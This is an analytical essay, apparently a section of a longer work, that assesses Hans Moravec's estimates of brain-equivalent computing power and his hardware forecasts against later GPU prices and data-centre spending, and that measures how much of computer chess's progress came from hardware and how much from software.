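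Control was also a problem for the Condor. An ordinary aeroplane banks by generating more lift on one wing than the other, but with such a long, slow wing the extra drag on that side tended to swing the aircraft the wrong way. The team solved this by tilting the small wing at the front and twisting the main wing with wires, much as the Wrights had. Because they could repair the Condor quickly after a crash, they tried many more changes than teams that had spent years on one delicate aircraft.

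### What corresponds to what in AI

Moravec was right that there is a minimum power requirement, and that ingenuity doesn't help much far below it. Henson's carriage could not have flown on 50 horsepower. But the minimum depends on the design and the job, and in aviation it fell by a large factor in 74 years. The claim that "with enough power anything will fly" is also too strong, since Langley's machine had four times the Flyer's power but fell into a river.

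In AI, power corresponds to computing speed and the lift-to-drag ratio to algorithmic efficiency, since a better algorithm reduces the computation a task needs, as a better wing reduces the power needed to fly. Propeller efficiency is closer to the share of a computer's advertised speed that a program can actually use, and Moravec later had trouble using enough of the Connection Machine's speed. The Condor's low weight and speed correspond to making the task easier, as Moravec did when he let his cart take five hours to cross a room.

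Control is harder to match to something in AI, but the nearest equivalent is probably a way to detect and correct a program's errors. In the 1960s researchers could build neural networks with several layers but did not know how to train them. The missing method was backpropagation, which works out how much each number in the network contributed to an error, so that the computer can adjust them all. Versions of it already existed in other fields. A much faster computer would have run an untrained network more quickly without improving its answers. McCarthy's doubt about current ideas concerned this kind of gap, though he didn't put it in terms of flight.

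The comparison is weakest on time. An aeroplane with half the power it needs stays on the ground, because its engine must supply that power throughout the flight. A slow computer can usually do the same computation by running longer, so the threshold is much sharper in flight than in most of AI.

In another respect, the comparison understates Moravec's case. The Wrights' engine did not help them design its successor, but AI researchers use computers both to run their programs, as the Wrights used their engine to fly, and to test new designs, as the Wrights used their wind tunnel.

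The Wrights could also calculate roughly how powerful their engine had to be before they had one, because they knew what the machine would weigh and had measured how its wings behaved. Nobody in 1976 had an equivalent way to calculate the computing power needed for vision or reasoning, so Moravec had to estimate it from the nervous system.

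## Moravec's forecast of human-level hardware by the 2020s

In the 1980s Moravec replaced both of his 1976 estimates of the brain's computing power with one based on the retina. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he used it to predict that cheap machines would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. The forecast can be checked because it gives a speed, a price and a date.

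### From the retina to the brain

The retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, picks out edges and movement and reports them through the million fibres of the optic nerve. Moravec counted each fibre as one detection, repeated about ten times a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to make one such detection from a video image. This gives

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions per second,

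or 1,000 MIPS. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The retina figure is better supported than the 1976 vision estimate, because physiologists knew what this tissue did and programmers had written code that did much the same. The weak step is the multiplication by 100,000, which assumes that the rest of the brain computes as much per unit of volume as the retina does. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) calls this a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". The ratio is also doubtful, because Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but anatomists put its area at about 11 square centimetres. With that area and his thickness, the brain is only about 2,700 times as large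 as the retina, and the estimate falls to about 3 million MIPS.

Others thought the figure was too low. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published comments on the article with Moravec's replies, including the exchange with Hanson. In one comment, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be 10 to 100 times too small. This seems to be a slip, since a smaller ratio than Moravec's would mean his estimate was too large.

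Sandberg made a separate calculation that does not have this problem. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of neurons, each connected to about 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and a computer needs one instruction to handle each signal, the total is 10^16 instructions per second, or 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate.

Moravec answered that counting signals is a poor way to measure computation, because what matters is the result and "not the fuss in doing it". He also defended using volume instead of the number of neurons, arguing that a large neuron with many connections may do the work of dozens of small ones, and that evolution favors neither if they take up the same space and energy. Another commenter, Paul Hughes, thought that structures inside each neuron might add a factor of 100. Moravec replied that his method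 starts from what the whole retina does, so it already accounts for any such structures, unless the retina does something that nobody has noticed.

Moravec's reply to Hughes is persuasive for the retina, but not for the rest of the brain, where nobody knew what the tissue achieved. Later researchers' estimates of the brain's computing power also differ widely. Still, if computers double in speed every year, a target a hundred times higher delays the forecast date by less than seven years.

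Moravec also listed what robot vision programs had managed at different speeds.

| Speed | What the programs could do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Follow a white line or a white spot |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches, as cruise missiles did |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

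The listed computing speeds are thresholds only for robots that have to keep up with events. Existing programs could find objects in clutter in about an hour at 10 MIPS, and in under four seconds at 10,000 MIPS.

### The price curve

To estimate when computers would reach 100 million MIPS, Moravec collected the speeds and prices of about 150 machines, from the mechanical calculators of 1900 to the personal computers of 1997. He then plotted how many MIPS $1,000 would buy. The amount rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. It doubled about every two years in the decades after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months by the late 1990s.

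Moravec (1998) writes in *Power and Presence* that a 1997 personal computer ran at a little over 100 MIPS. To reach human level, it had to become about a million times faster, which takes 20 doublings. That would happen in about 2017 if speed doubled every year, 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, and 2037 if it doubled every two years. Hardware could therefore reach human level in the 2020s even if growth slowed somewhat from its late-1990s pace.

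Many engineers expected progress in chips to end soon. Moravec answered that engineers had said the same in the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip were about 3 micrometres across. Solutions already existed in research laboratories, and companies paid to develop them once they needed them. This is a fair reason to distrust any particular warning, but it doesn't show that the pace will continue.

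Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, found that performance per dollar improved by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. This agrees with Moravec's curve but is not independent support for it, because much of the data came from Moravec, as *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, points out. AI Impacts also found much slower growth in data from about 2011 to 2017. The research institute Epoch AI found that performance per dollar has grown faster again since 2023 for the chips that AI companies buy.

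| Period | Source | Growth per year | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–2001 | Nordhaus | 55% | 5 years |
| Late 1990s | Moravec | 100% | 3 years |
| 2011–2017 | AI Impacts | 15–26% | 10–16 years |
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 49% | 6 years |

### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec blamed AI's slow progress before the 1990s on its researchers' computers, which had become cheaper but not faster. He wrote that general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS.

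From the mid-1960s to the late 1980s, AI laboratories bought cheaper computers rather than faster ones. In the mid-1960s, AI programs ran on machines that cost around $10 million, because the Soviet launch of Sputnik had frightened the American government into funding almost any promising technology. Funding shrank after the Vietnam War, and laboratories made do with $1 million machines. They bought $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later in the decade. All of these machines ran at about 1 MIPS, so the lower prices let more researchers have their own computers but did not make programs run faster.

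By 1990 a machine of that speed cost about $1,000, and there was little reason to buy anything cheaper. After that, programs ran faster as chips improved. Moravec estimated that individual AI and robotics programs had 30 MIPS available in 1994 and 500 MIPS in 1998. Over the same period, computers began to read printed text reliably, take dictation and steer vehicles across the country.

One of his examples is EQP, a theorem-proving program that in 1996 proved an algebra conjecture mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The run took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken almost five years on a 1-MIPS machine. A laboratory could in principle have run it that long, but nobody would have started without a good reason to expect a proof.

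This is better evidence than a chart in which everything rises together, because computing power stayed flat for three decades and then jumped. But other things also changed around 1990. Moravec describes programs that learned from examples replacing hand-tuned ones. Carnegie Mellon's speech recogniser, Sphinx II, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Faster computers made this kind of learning practical, but it also required people to collect the recordings.

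Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to determine the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, then funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it was the best computer available to anyone in AI, then Moravec had to show that this machine had also stayed at 1 MIPS. Hanson recalled that some laboratories had Connection Machines before 1990. Moravec answered that other users had found those machines as awkward as he had, and that only a few fields, such as chess, oil exploration and intelligence gathering, had regular access to the largest machines.

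Moravec granted that moving all the computers to 1% of the laboratories would give each a hundred times the power, a lead of about seven years. But he guessed that the political reaction would cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that by Moravec's own logic the move should still be worthwhile, since a tenth of the money spread over a hundredth of the researchers would give each researcher ten times as much.

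Moravec worked through a simple model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with its support. The workstation runs at 100 MIPS in year 1, the price of computing halves every year, and AI needs 100 million MIPS. The total budget is $200 million a year.

| Researchers | Computing power for each | AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | Year 20 |
| 500 | 2 workstations | Year 19 |
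| 125 | 8 workstations | Year 17 |
| 10 | 100 workstations | Year 14 |

Dismissing 99% of the field would bring AI forward by only six years, because computing power would soon have doubled as many times without the extra spending. Moravec did not count the salaries saved. If that money also went on computers, the ten remaining researchers would have almost twice as much computing power and would reach AI about a year earlier still.

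The model assumes that the remaining researchers can make every discovery the full thousand would have made. Moravec disagreed because he thought progress came from a lot of trial and error, and that ten people would not have "enough lottery tickets". Hanson said that the model therefore needed a production function, a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers and computers yields per year. Without one, he noted, the model could absurdly recommend stopping all AI research and hiring millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough, if adding workers never brought diminishing returns.

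Hanson's criticism is a good one, because Moravec had evidence that faster computers helped but no measure of how much they helped compared with more people or more data. When Hanson asked whether progress would also follow hardware in fields that needed huge amounts of knowledge, Moravec said that computing power was the "pacing factor" for the time being, and that larger systems would soon need much more experimentation and data gathering.

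### The rising flood

Moravec compared the advance of computing power to a flood covering a landscape of human abilities, in which the height of each place shows how good people are at that skill. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the mountain peaks. The water began to cover the lowlands around the middle of the twentieth century and was reaching the foothills in 1998. He expected it to cover the peaks within another fifty years.

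In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) noted that programs of the 1960s and 1970s could solve logic and calculus problems about as well as a college freshman, while robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and evolution has given these skills large, efficient parts of the brain. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, and people do it badly with brain tissue that evolved for other purposes. A computer therefore needs far less power to match a person at chess than at walking through a crowd. Moravec thought chess supported his brain estimate. He rated Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at about 3 million MIPS when it played chess, a thirtieth of his estimate for the whole human brain.

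In Moravec's flood metaphor, the order in which machines acquire skills depends only on computing power. Wlodzislaw Duch, a computational intelligence researcher in Poland, objected to this in his comment on the article. He recalled that Japan's fifth-generation computer project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make, and that little had come of it. He called speed "just one necessary condition" and said the other was the right structure, including ways to represent knowledge, time and space.

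Moravec replied that scale mattered much more than most AI researchers thought. He pointed out that nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence, though its brain is only about a thousand times smaller than a person's. Computers had fallen short by a factor of a hundred million. He added that evolution had found a path to intelligence in small steps, each useful in itself, and that engineers could follow it and occasionally look at the biological answers. This is a good argument that much smaller machines could not have succeeded, but it doesn't answer Duch, who had accepted that speed was necessary. A computer as powerful as a human brain still needs a program, and whether engineers find it soon depends on how much of evolution's search they have to repeat.

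Moravec planned to retrace evolution with robots. In 2000 he expected a general-purpose robot with the mind of a lizard, at 5,000 MIPS, by 2010. Later generations would have minds like those of a mouse at 100,000 MIPS, a monkey at 5 million and a human at 100 million. In 1991 he had predicted that robots that could reason like people would arrive between 2030 and 2040. So he did not expect human-level AI to arrive as soon as the hardware became cheap.

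### How the dates moved

In 2004 Moravec wrote a short history of his own forecasts.

| Time of forecast | Speed needed, per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–76 | 10^12 | A million linked processors, built by an effort like the Apollo programme | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with funding like that of the weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
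| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's predicted date for human-level hardware slipped by about fifteen years and then by about thirty more. He gave up the early dates because he saw that no government would pay for the machine. His forecast from the late 1970s was right about hardware. By 1998 the largest supercomputers ran at a few million MIPS, or a few times 10^12 instructions per second. They belonged mostly to weapons laboratories, however, so nobody in AI could find out whether such a machine was enough. By then Moravec had also raised his estimate of the computing power required a hundredfold.

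In the mid-1980s Moravec scaled up from the retina by counting neurons. In the 1990s he switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and this raised the required speed tenfold. He also cut the assumed price of the machine tenfold. The forecast date hardly moved, because computers had improved faster than he had expected. His forecast was therefore fairly stable from the mid-1980s on, and it is fair to judge him on it.

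### What 10^14 operations per second costs in 2026

The closest match to the machine Moravec forecast is a graphics card, the RTX 5090, which Nvidia announced in January 2025 at $1,999. Its specified peak speed, about 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s, is almost exactly the figure Moravec chose for the brain. Consumer prices roughly doubled between 1997 and 2025, so the card's price was about $1,000 in 1997 dollars, and by its specifications his forecast came true in early 2025.

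That soon stopped being true. In 2026 the cheapest RTX 5090 in the United States cost $4,999 because manufacturers were diverting components to AI data centres, according to *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* (Tom's Hardware). *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that graphics cards became 35% more expensive in three months. The table shows the cost of 10^14 FLOP/s with three cards from the same series, based on Tom's Hardware's prices and Nvidia's peak speeds.

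| Card | Peak speed | Launch price | 2026 price | Cost of 10^14 FLOP/s at launch | Cost in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 1.05 × 10^14 | $1,999 | $4,999 | $1,900 | $4,800 |
| RTX 5080 | 5.6 × 10^13 | $999 | $1,549 | $1,800 | $2,800 |
| RTX 5060 | 1.9 × 10^13 | $299 | $448 | $1,600 | $2,300 |

Moravec's forecast was within a factor of about 2.5 after inflation, even at 2026 prices, though this excludes the cost of the rest of the computer. That is close for a forecast that spanned almost three decades and a millionfold change.

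Whether computers have reached Moravec's target depends on what counts as an operation. Moravec had in mind ordinary processors, which can run any program. A desktop processor with 16 cores that each complete about 20 billion instructions a second reaches around 320,000 MIPS, roughly one three-hundredth of his target. A graphics card gets its speed by doing the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, and it slows down badly on programs that do not suit this. It would be very good at the processing the retina does, and it is good at running neural networks.

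Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who commented on the article, questioned the assumption that the cheap machine had to be general-purpose. He suggested adding reprogrammable chips to an ordinary computer to speed up particular tasks. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helped, citing the graphics hardware of the day, but thought the advantage might not last. Graphics hardware kept its lead and made up for the slower growth of ordinary processors.

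The forecast failed on memory. Moravec estimated that the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, store about one byte each, or 100 million megabytes. He thought this fitted his speed estimate well, since computers had long had about one megabyte for each MIPS. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes, about 0.03% of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Even at $3 a gigabyte, a typical price before the recent shortage, that much ordinary computer memory would cost about $300,000. Tom's Hardware reports that memory prices rose by 500% in a year.

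### Who paid for the large machines

No program lets an RTX 5090 do everything a person can do. The most capable AI systems are trained and run in data centres. In 1998 Moravec thought AI was unlikely to be developed on such expensive hardware any time soon. The largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power, but he saw no reason to tie up a $20 million machine "to develop one ersatz-human" when millions of real humans were available cheaply. He expected AI to have to wait until the hardware cost about $1,000.

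David Villa, another commenter, gave two reasons to pay for the machine immediately. First, it would settle whether human-level AI was possible, and physicists already spent far more to test their theories. Second, if $20 million came close to human intelligence, a little more might exceed it, and the resulting machines could help design better and cheaper ones. Moravec replied that the real cost would be at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that hardly anyone outside the field thought AI was important enough to justify it. He compared AI with atomic physics before the Second World War. He also saw little point in campaigning for the money, since it would bring AI forward by only a few years and he could work patiently towards "AI around 2020".

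Villa was closer to what happened. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, cost about $26,000 in 2025. At Epoch AI's prices, that much computing power would cost about $39 billion in H100s, or about $17 billion in the more efficient GB300, excluding buildings and electricity. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, so on Moravec's estimate the centre matches about 15 million brains. Epoch AI's chip sales figures add up to about $196 billion for 2025, including $60 billion in the last quarter.

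Moravec was wrong to contrast the exponential growth of computing power over time with the "merely linear increases bought by money", because spending can also grow exponentially, at least for some years. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models has risen 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold. Together these give roughly the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that it measures. Most of that growth therefore came from developers spending more, and a smaller part from the gains in performance per dollar on which he based his forecast. He should have recognized the importance of spending from his own history of the 1-MIPS decades, when falling budgets per machine cancelled out the same gains for thirty years.

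Moravec's 1998 article also contains an answer to his question about the ersatz human. He pointed out that programs, unlike animals, need to learn only once, because every customer's copy is "born" fully educated. He imagined large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, processing the training data and passing the results on to millions of machines. A company that can copy the result can spread the cost of an expensive computer over all its customers, so comparing that cost with one person's wage makes little sense.

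This is roughly how AI developers now work, though the difference is much larger than a thousandfold. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest runs of 2023, would take an RTX 5090 about 3,000 years at full speed. Moravec used the brain to estimate how fast a machine must be to run a finished mind, but he had no comparable estimate of the computation needed to produce one.

Moravec was partly right about where the money would come from. He told Villa that commercial development would eventually attract investment "dwarfing any government program", but he expected household and industrial robots to drive that investment.

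### Which skills fell first

Moravec correctly predicted that computers would master tasks such as chess before most physical and social skills. A computer beat the world chess champion decades before any robot could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. He also correctly expected robot vacuum cleaners to be the first mass-market household robots. The general-purpose robot he forecast for 2010 did not appear, even though ordinary desktop computers had passed 5,000 MIPS, the level he had named for it, well before then.

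Social interaction is the clearest exception to Moravec's order. He put it on the peaks with hand-eye coordination, but language models can now hold a written conversation on almost any subject, while robots still struggle with unfamiliar objects in ordinary homes. Written conversation is only part of social interaction, which also involves faces, gestures and timing. But in 1998 he expected machines to talk intelligently with anyone on any subject only when the water had covered the highest peaks.

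Moravec expected robots to learn to perceive and move before they learned to reason about the world. In 2000 he wrote that the symbols in a reasoning program are meaningless until a person interprets them, and that a robot's experience of physical things would supply that meaning. Language models instead became useful at reasoning, programming and conversation mainly by learning from text, without a body.

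A likely reason is that developers could copy an enormous amount of written language from the internet, but nobody had made a comparable record of what people's hands feel and do when they wash dishes or tie shoelaces. If so, the height of a skill in Moravec's landscape depends partly on how much knowledge of it AI can learn from. Hanson suggested something close to this in 1998.

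## Computer chess: how much was hardware and how much software

Chess offers a cleaner test of Moravec's argument than most of AI. People and programs have ratings on similar scales, and old programs still run on new computers, so an experimenter can change the hardware and keep the software the same. Chess programs also weren't limited to 1 MIPS for decades, as other AI programs were. Moravec wrote that companies such as IBM, Control Data, AT&T and Cray lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Over forty years, the number of move sequences that programs could examine rose about ten-million-fold, and their play improved from terrible to world-champion level.

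### How a chess program searches

Most chess programs follow a design that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The program generates every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the positions at the end of each line, mainly by counting pieces. It then works backwards from those scores, assuming that the program will always pick the move with the highest score and the opponent the move with the lowest.

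Chess programmers call one move by one player a ply. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so each extra ply would multiply the work by about 35. A method called alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work. Suppose a move would let the opponent capture the program's queen for nothing. That reply is enough to reject the move, so the program can skip the opponent's other replies. If the program examines good moves first, each extra ply multiplies the work by only about six, the square root of 35. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, gives a similar figure: four more plies usually mean up to a thousand times as many positions, or up to about 5.6 times per ply.

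A computer a thousand times faster looks only about four plies further ahead. Software can sometimes gain as much with far less computation. A program that stops at a fixed depth may count capturing a pawn as a gain and miss that the opponent then takes its queen. Quiescence search avoids this by following captures past the limit until neither side would gain from another capture. Hsu cites an early measurement in which this helped as much as searching four plies deeper, although it only multiplies the number of positions searched by two to four. Getting the same improvement from speed alone would have required a computer several hundred times faster.

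### One program against itself

The Elo system rates players so that the difference between two ratings predicts the score when they meet, with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, 200 points 76%, and 400 points 91%. Grandmasters usually have ratings of about 2,500 or more, and Kasparov's was about 2,815 when he played Deep Blue in 1997.

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs measured how much deeper search improved the play of Belle, a chess machine he had built. He played it against copies of itself that differed only in how far they searched. Searching three plies, Belle scored 4 out of 20 against the copy that searched four, a deficit of about 240 rating points. Searching four plies against five, it scored 5.5 out of 20, a deficit of about 170. With only twenty games in each match, luck could easily have moved either figure by a hundred points.

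Thompson then played every search depth from four to nine plies against every other, again with twenty games per pairing. Each extra ply added about 200 points for ratings between 1,400 and 2,000, according to Grace's (2013) review of software progress, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. Each extra ply multiplied the work by six, so this is nearly 80 points per doubling of speed. The gains were smaller above 2,000 points.

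This is unusually direct evidence that more computing power improves performance when nothing else changes. Thompson recalled in 2005 that he had used it in the early 1980s to calculate roughly that a program searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. In its 1997 match, Deep Blue searched about 12 plies, and up to about 40 along lines with forced replies. Thompson gave this account after the match, so hindsight may have made his forecast seem more accurate than it was.

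### Deep Blue as a check on the brain estimate

Deep Blue was an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors. It also had 480 special chess chips according to Hsu, who designed them, though Moravec gives the number as 256. It examined about 200 million positions a second. Moravec multiplied this by the roughly 16,000 instructions that an ordinary computer needs per position to get about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the 100 million he estimated for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to a task as strange as chess. Since Deep Blue and Kasparov were nearly equal, he took the match as support for his estimate of the brain's computing power.

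Moravec had no independent reason to expect Deep Blue to need a thirtieth of the brain's computing power. Hsu estimates the work per position at up to 40,000 instructions, which makes Deep Blue equivalent to about 8 million MIPS, or a twelfth of the brain. Moravec could have called a twelfth plausible too, or a three-hundredth. Only a machine that needed more than 100 million MIPS would have contradicted him, and even then he could have blamed its program.

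The figure also depends more on Deep Blue's software than on chess itself. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, by simulating 10,000 matches between it, slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. He converted the search speeds into MIPS and found that Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level, which he took to be 2,850 Elo points, at only 68 MIPS. On Moravec's reasoning, Kasparov would then have been using about one part in 1.5 million of his brain. That might be true, since Moravec himself thought people were bad at abstract reasoning. But the same reasoning gives a thirtieth when applied to Deep Blue, so it can't tell us how powerful the brain is.

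Speed alone did not win Deep Blue the 1997 match against Kasparov. A slower version had played him in 1996 and was level after four games, but he then found its weaknesses and won the last two. For the rematch, Hsu's team put chess knowledge ahead of speed. They built more of it into the chips and made it possible to adjust, between games, how much each feature of a position counted. The 1997 machine was also two to four times as fast, so it is unclear from the match whether the added knowledge or the added speed mattered more.

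Hsu reports that early in 1997 his team ran a single chip at about the search speed of the best commercial programs on a PC, and it won all ten games against two of them. Much of the extra chess knowledge that seems to explain this result was extra computation, because the chip and the PC were equal only in positions per second. By Hsu's count, the chip did up to 40,000 instructions' worth of work on each position, probably at least ten times what the PC could do at that speed.

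### Estimates from the historical record

Chess programs improved by about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and Grace found the evidence consistent with hardware causing about half of this, though her estimates are noisy. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates programs, moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a newer operating system. The average program gained 120 points, but after subtracting the likely effect of the other changes, Grace could attribute only 0 to 30 points to the doubled speed. People on chess forums usually estimate that doubling the speed adds about 60. If speed doubles every two years, it would account for 30 of the 50 points gained each year at 60 points per doubling, but only 15 at 30 points per doubling.

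Grace found similar proportions outside chess. Hardware seemed to explain about half the progress in Go and in a set of physics simulations. Across the six fields she studied, gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. She warned that the published examples were often chosen because their software had improved quickly, which would exaggerate the role of software.

A team led by Neil Thompson of MIT (not Ken Thompson, who built Belle) credits hardware with much more. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), the team collected records from five fields and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

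| Field | Data | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 programs, 1957–2019 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 results since 1990 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather forecasting | US temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error smaller by about 0.3°F | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 programs | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% |
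| Oil exploration | BP's exploratory offshore wells | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

In all five fields, performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time computing power grew tenfold. In chess, this is because searching each additional ply takes several times as much computation as the one before. Similarly, doubling the resolution of a weather forecast in all three dimensions takes about eight times as much computation.

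The last column measures how closely the data follow the line, not how much of the progress computing power caused. The programs of 2019 had better software than those of 1957 as well as faster hardware, so the gains attributed to hardware include those from anything that improved alongside it. Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that computing power helps. US weather forecasters, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. Such experiments show that hardware matters, but not that it caused 88% of the progress.

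Some of the data are also limited. The team read about 200 papers on protein folding but found usable computing power figures for only five programs. Two of these were versions of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which also introduced new methods. For oil, the team planned to study four companies but could use data from only one. The 85% applies to what remained after they removed the trend of wells becoming harder to find.

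Go fits the line least well. Go programs improved sharply in 2006 when they adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position partly by playing many quick games from it to the end. A new method like this can cause a jump in playing strength that has little to do with that year's hardware.

### Swapping programs and machines

A better way to separate the effects of hardware and software is to run an old program on a new computer and a new program on an old one. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version of this experiment. He suspected that progress came from better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers.

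Hippke had already done half of the experiment with Stockfish 8. In *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) did the other half with Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s that was rated 2,415 on a Pentium PC of that time. Hippke gave Rebel about 200 times as much computation per move and played it 1,911 times against Stockfish 13, a program from 2021. Rebel drew 18 games and lost the rest, which gave it a rating of 2,689, about 941 points below Stockfish's 3,630.

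Together with the earlier result for Stockfish 8, this gives a rating for each combination of software and hardware.

| | Mid-1990s PC | PC of about 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 |
| Stockfish | about 2,850 | 3,630 |

The total gain is 1,215 points. If we upgrade the computer first, hardware adds 274 points and software adds 941, so hardware accounts for 23% of the gain, which is the split Hippke reports. If we upgrade the program first, software adds 435 points and hardware adds 780, or 64%. The new program's rating on the old computer (lower left) is the least certain figure, because it comes from an earlier version of Stockfish on a somewhat slower PC than Rebel's. If the true rating were 3,000, hardware's share would still be 52% with the program upgraded first.

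The hardware and software shares depend on which upgrade is counted first, because each adds more when the other is already in place. Better software alone adds 435 points and better hardware alone adds 274, for a total of 709. The other 506 points appear only when a program has both. They correspond to Christiano's third source, and there is no correct way to divide them between hardware and software.

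Alpha-beta pruning helps far more on a computer fast enough to search deeply. With 35 moves per position and perfect ordering, it reduces the work of a two-ply search by a factor of 18 and that of an eight-ply search by a factor of about 750,000. Neural networks are a more recent example of software whose advantage depends on fast hardware. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network to judge positions, needed twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to play at the same level on a 1990s PC, although such programs can beat traditional ones on modern hardware. Some methods for training language models also help only at large scale.

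Hippke's results also explain some of the disagreement between the other estimates. The line fitted by Thompson and colleagues predicts a gain of about 560 points from 200 times the computing power, but Rebel gained only half of that. Part of the difference is that extra speed helps strong programs less, and the rest is probably software improvement that is counted as a hardware gain in the fitted line. Hardware's share also depends on the length of the period. From 2013 to 2021, comparable PCs became about eight times as fast, which was enough to close half of the 379-point gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. Hippke puts hardware's share at about 50% over ten years and 22% over twenty-five, in both cases measured by running the old program on the new computer.

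The 379 points come from a rating list that includes many different programs. Stockfish's developers got 631 points when they played its versions against each other. Ken Thompson's matches between copies of Belle may also have exaggerated the value of search depth, because they too matched a program against itself.

### Whether chess had a threshold

Chess programs improved gradually rather than becoming strong suddenly at some level of hardware. AI Impacts looked for jumps in the ratings of the best programs from 1984 to 2018 and found none worth ten years of normal progress; the largest, in 2008, was worth about four. The defeat of Kasparov was less of a turning point than it seemed, because six games are too few to prove who was stronger. According to Grace, the best program's rating passed the best human's in 2006.

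Any given program needs a minimum speed to beat the world champion, because both players have a clock, and the time allowed makes a large difference. A computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977, in a game with five minutes for each player, but none won at normal tournament speed until eleven years later. At about three minutes a move, Deep Blue won with the equivalent of 3 to 8 million MIPS, while Stockfish 8 needs about 68 MIPS. The comparison is rough, since Deep Blue's figure is a conversion from special chips and nobody has tested Stockfish on a 1990s PC against a human champion. But Hippke thinks his estimates of computing power are off by less than 50%, and even with a tenfold error, Deep Blue would have used several thousand times as much computing power as Stockfish needs.

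Chess therefore had a hardware overhang in the 1990s. An ordinary 1994 desktop computer with a 100 MHz Intel 486 processor was fast enough to play at Kasparov's level, but nobody had yet written the software. This was three years before Deep Blue beat him, and the desktop cost a tiny fraction as much. Supercomputers could perhaps have done it even earlier. Cray Blitz, one of the best chess programs of the mid-1980s, ran on a Cray whose processors could each start about 100 million instructions a second, though it is unclear how well a program like Stockfish would have run on that machine.

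Hippke found that Stockfish's advantage narrows on PCs of the 1980s, because a very slow computer can't search far enough to benefit from good software. The 1-MIPS PDP-10 would need almost three and a half hours per move to do the work Stockfish does in three minutes at 68 MIPS, even if the program fitted in its memory. McCarthy believed that existing computers would be sufficient with good enough programming. That was true for chess in 1994 but, as far as anyone knows, not in 1976.

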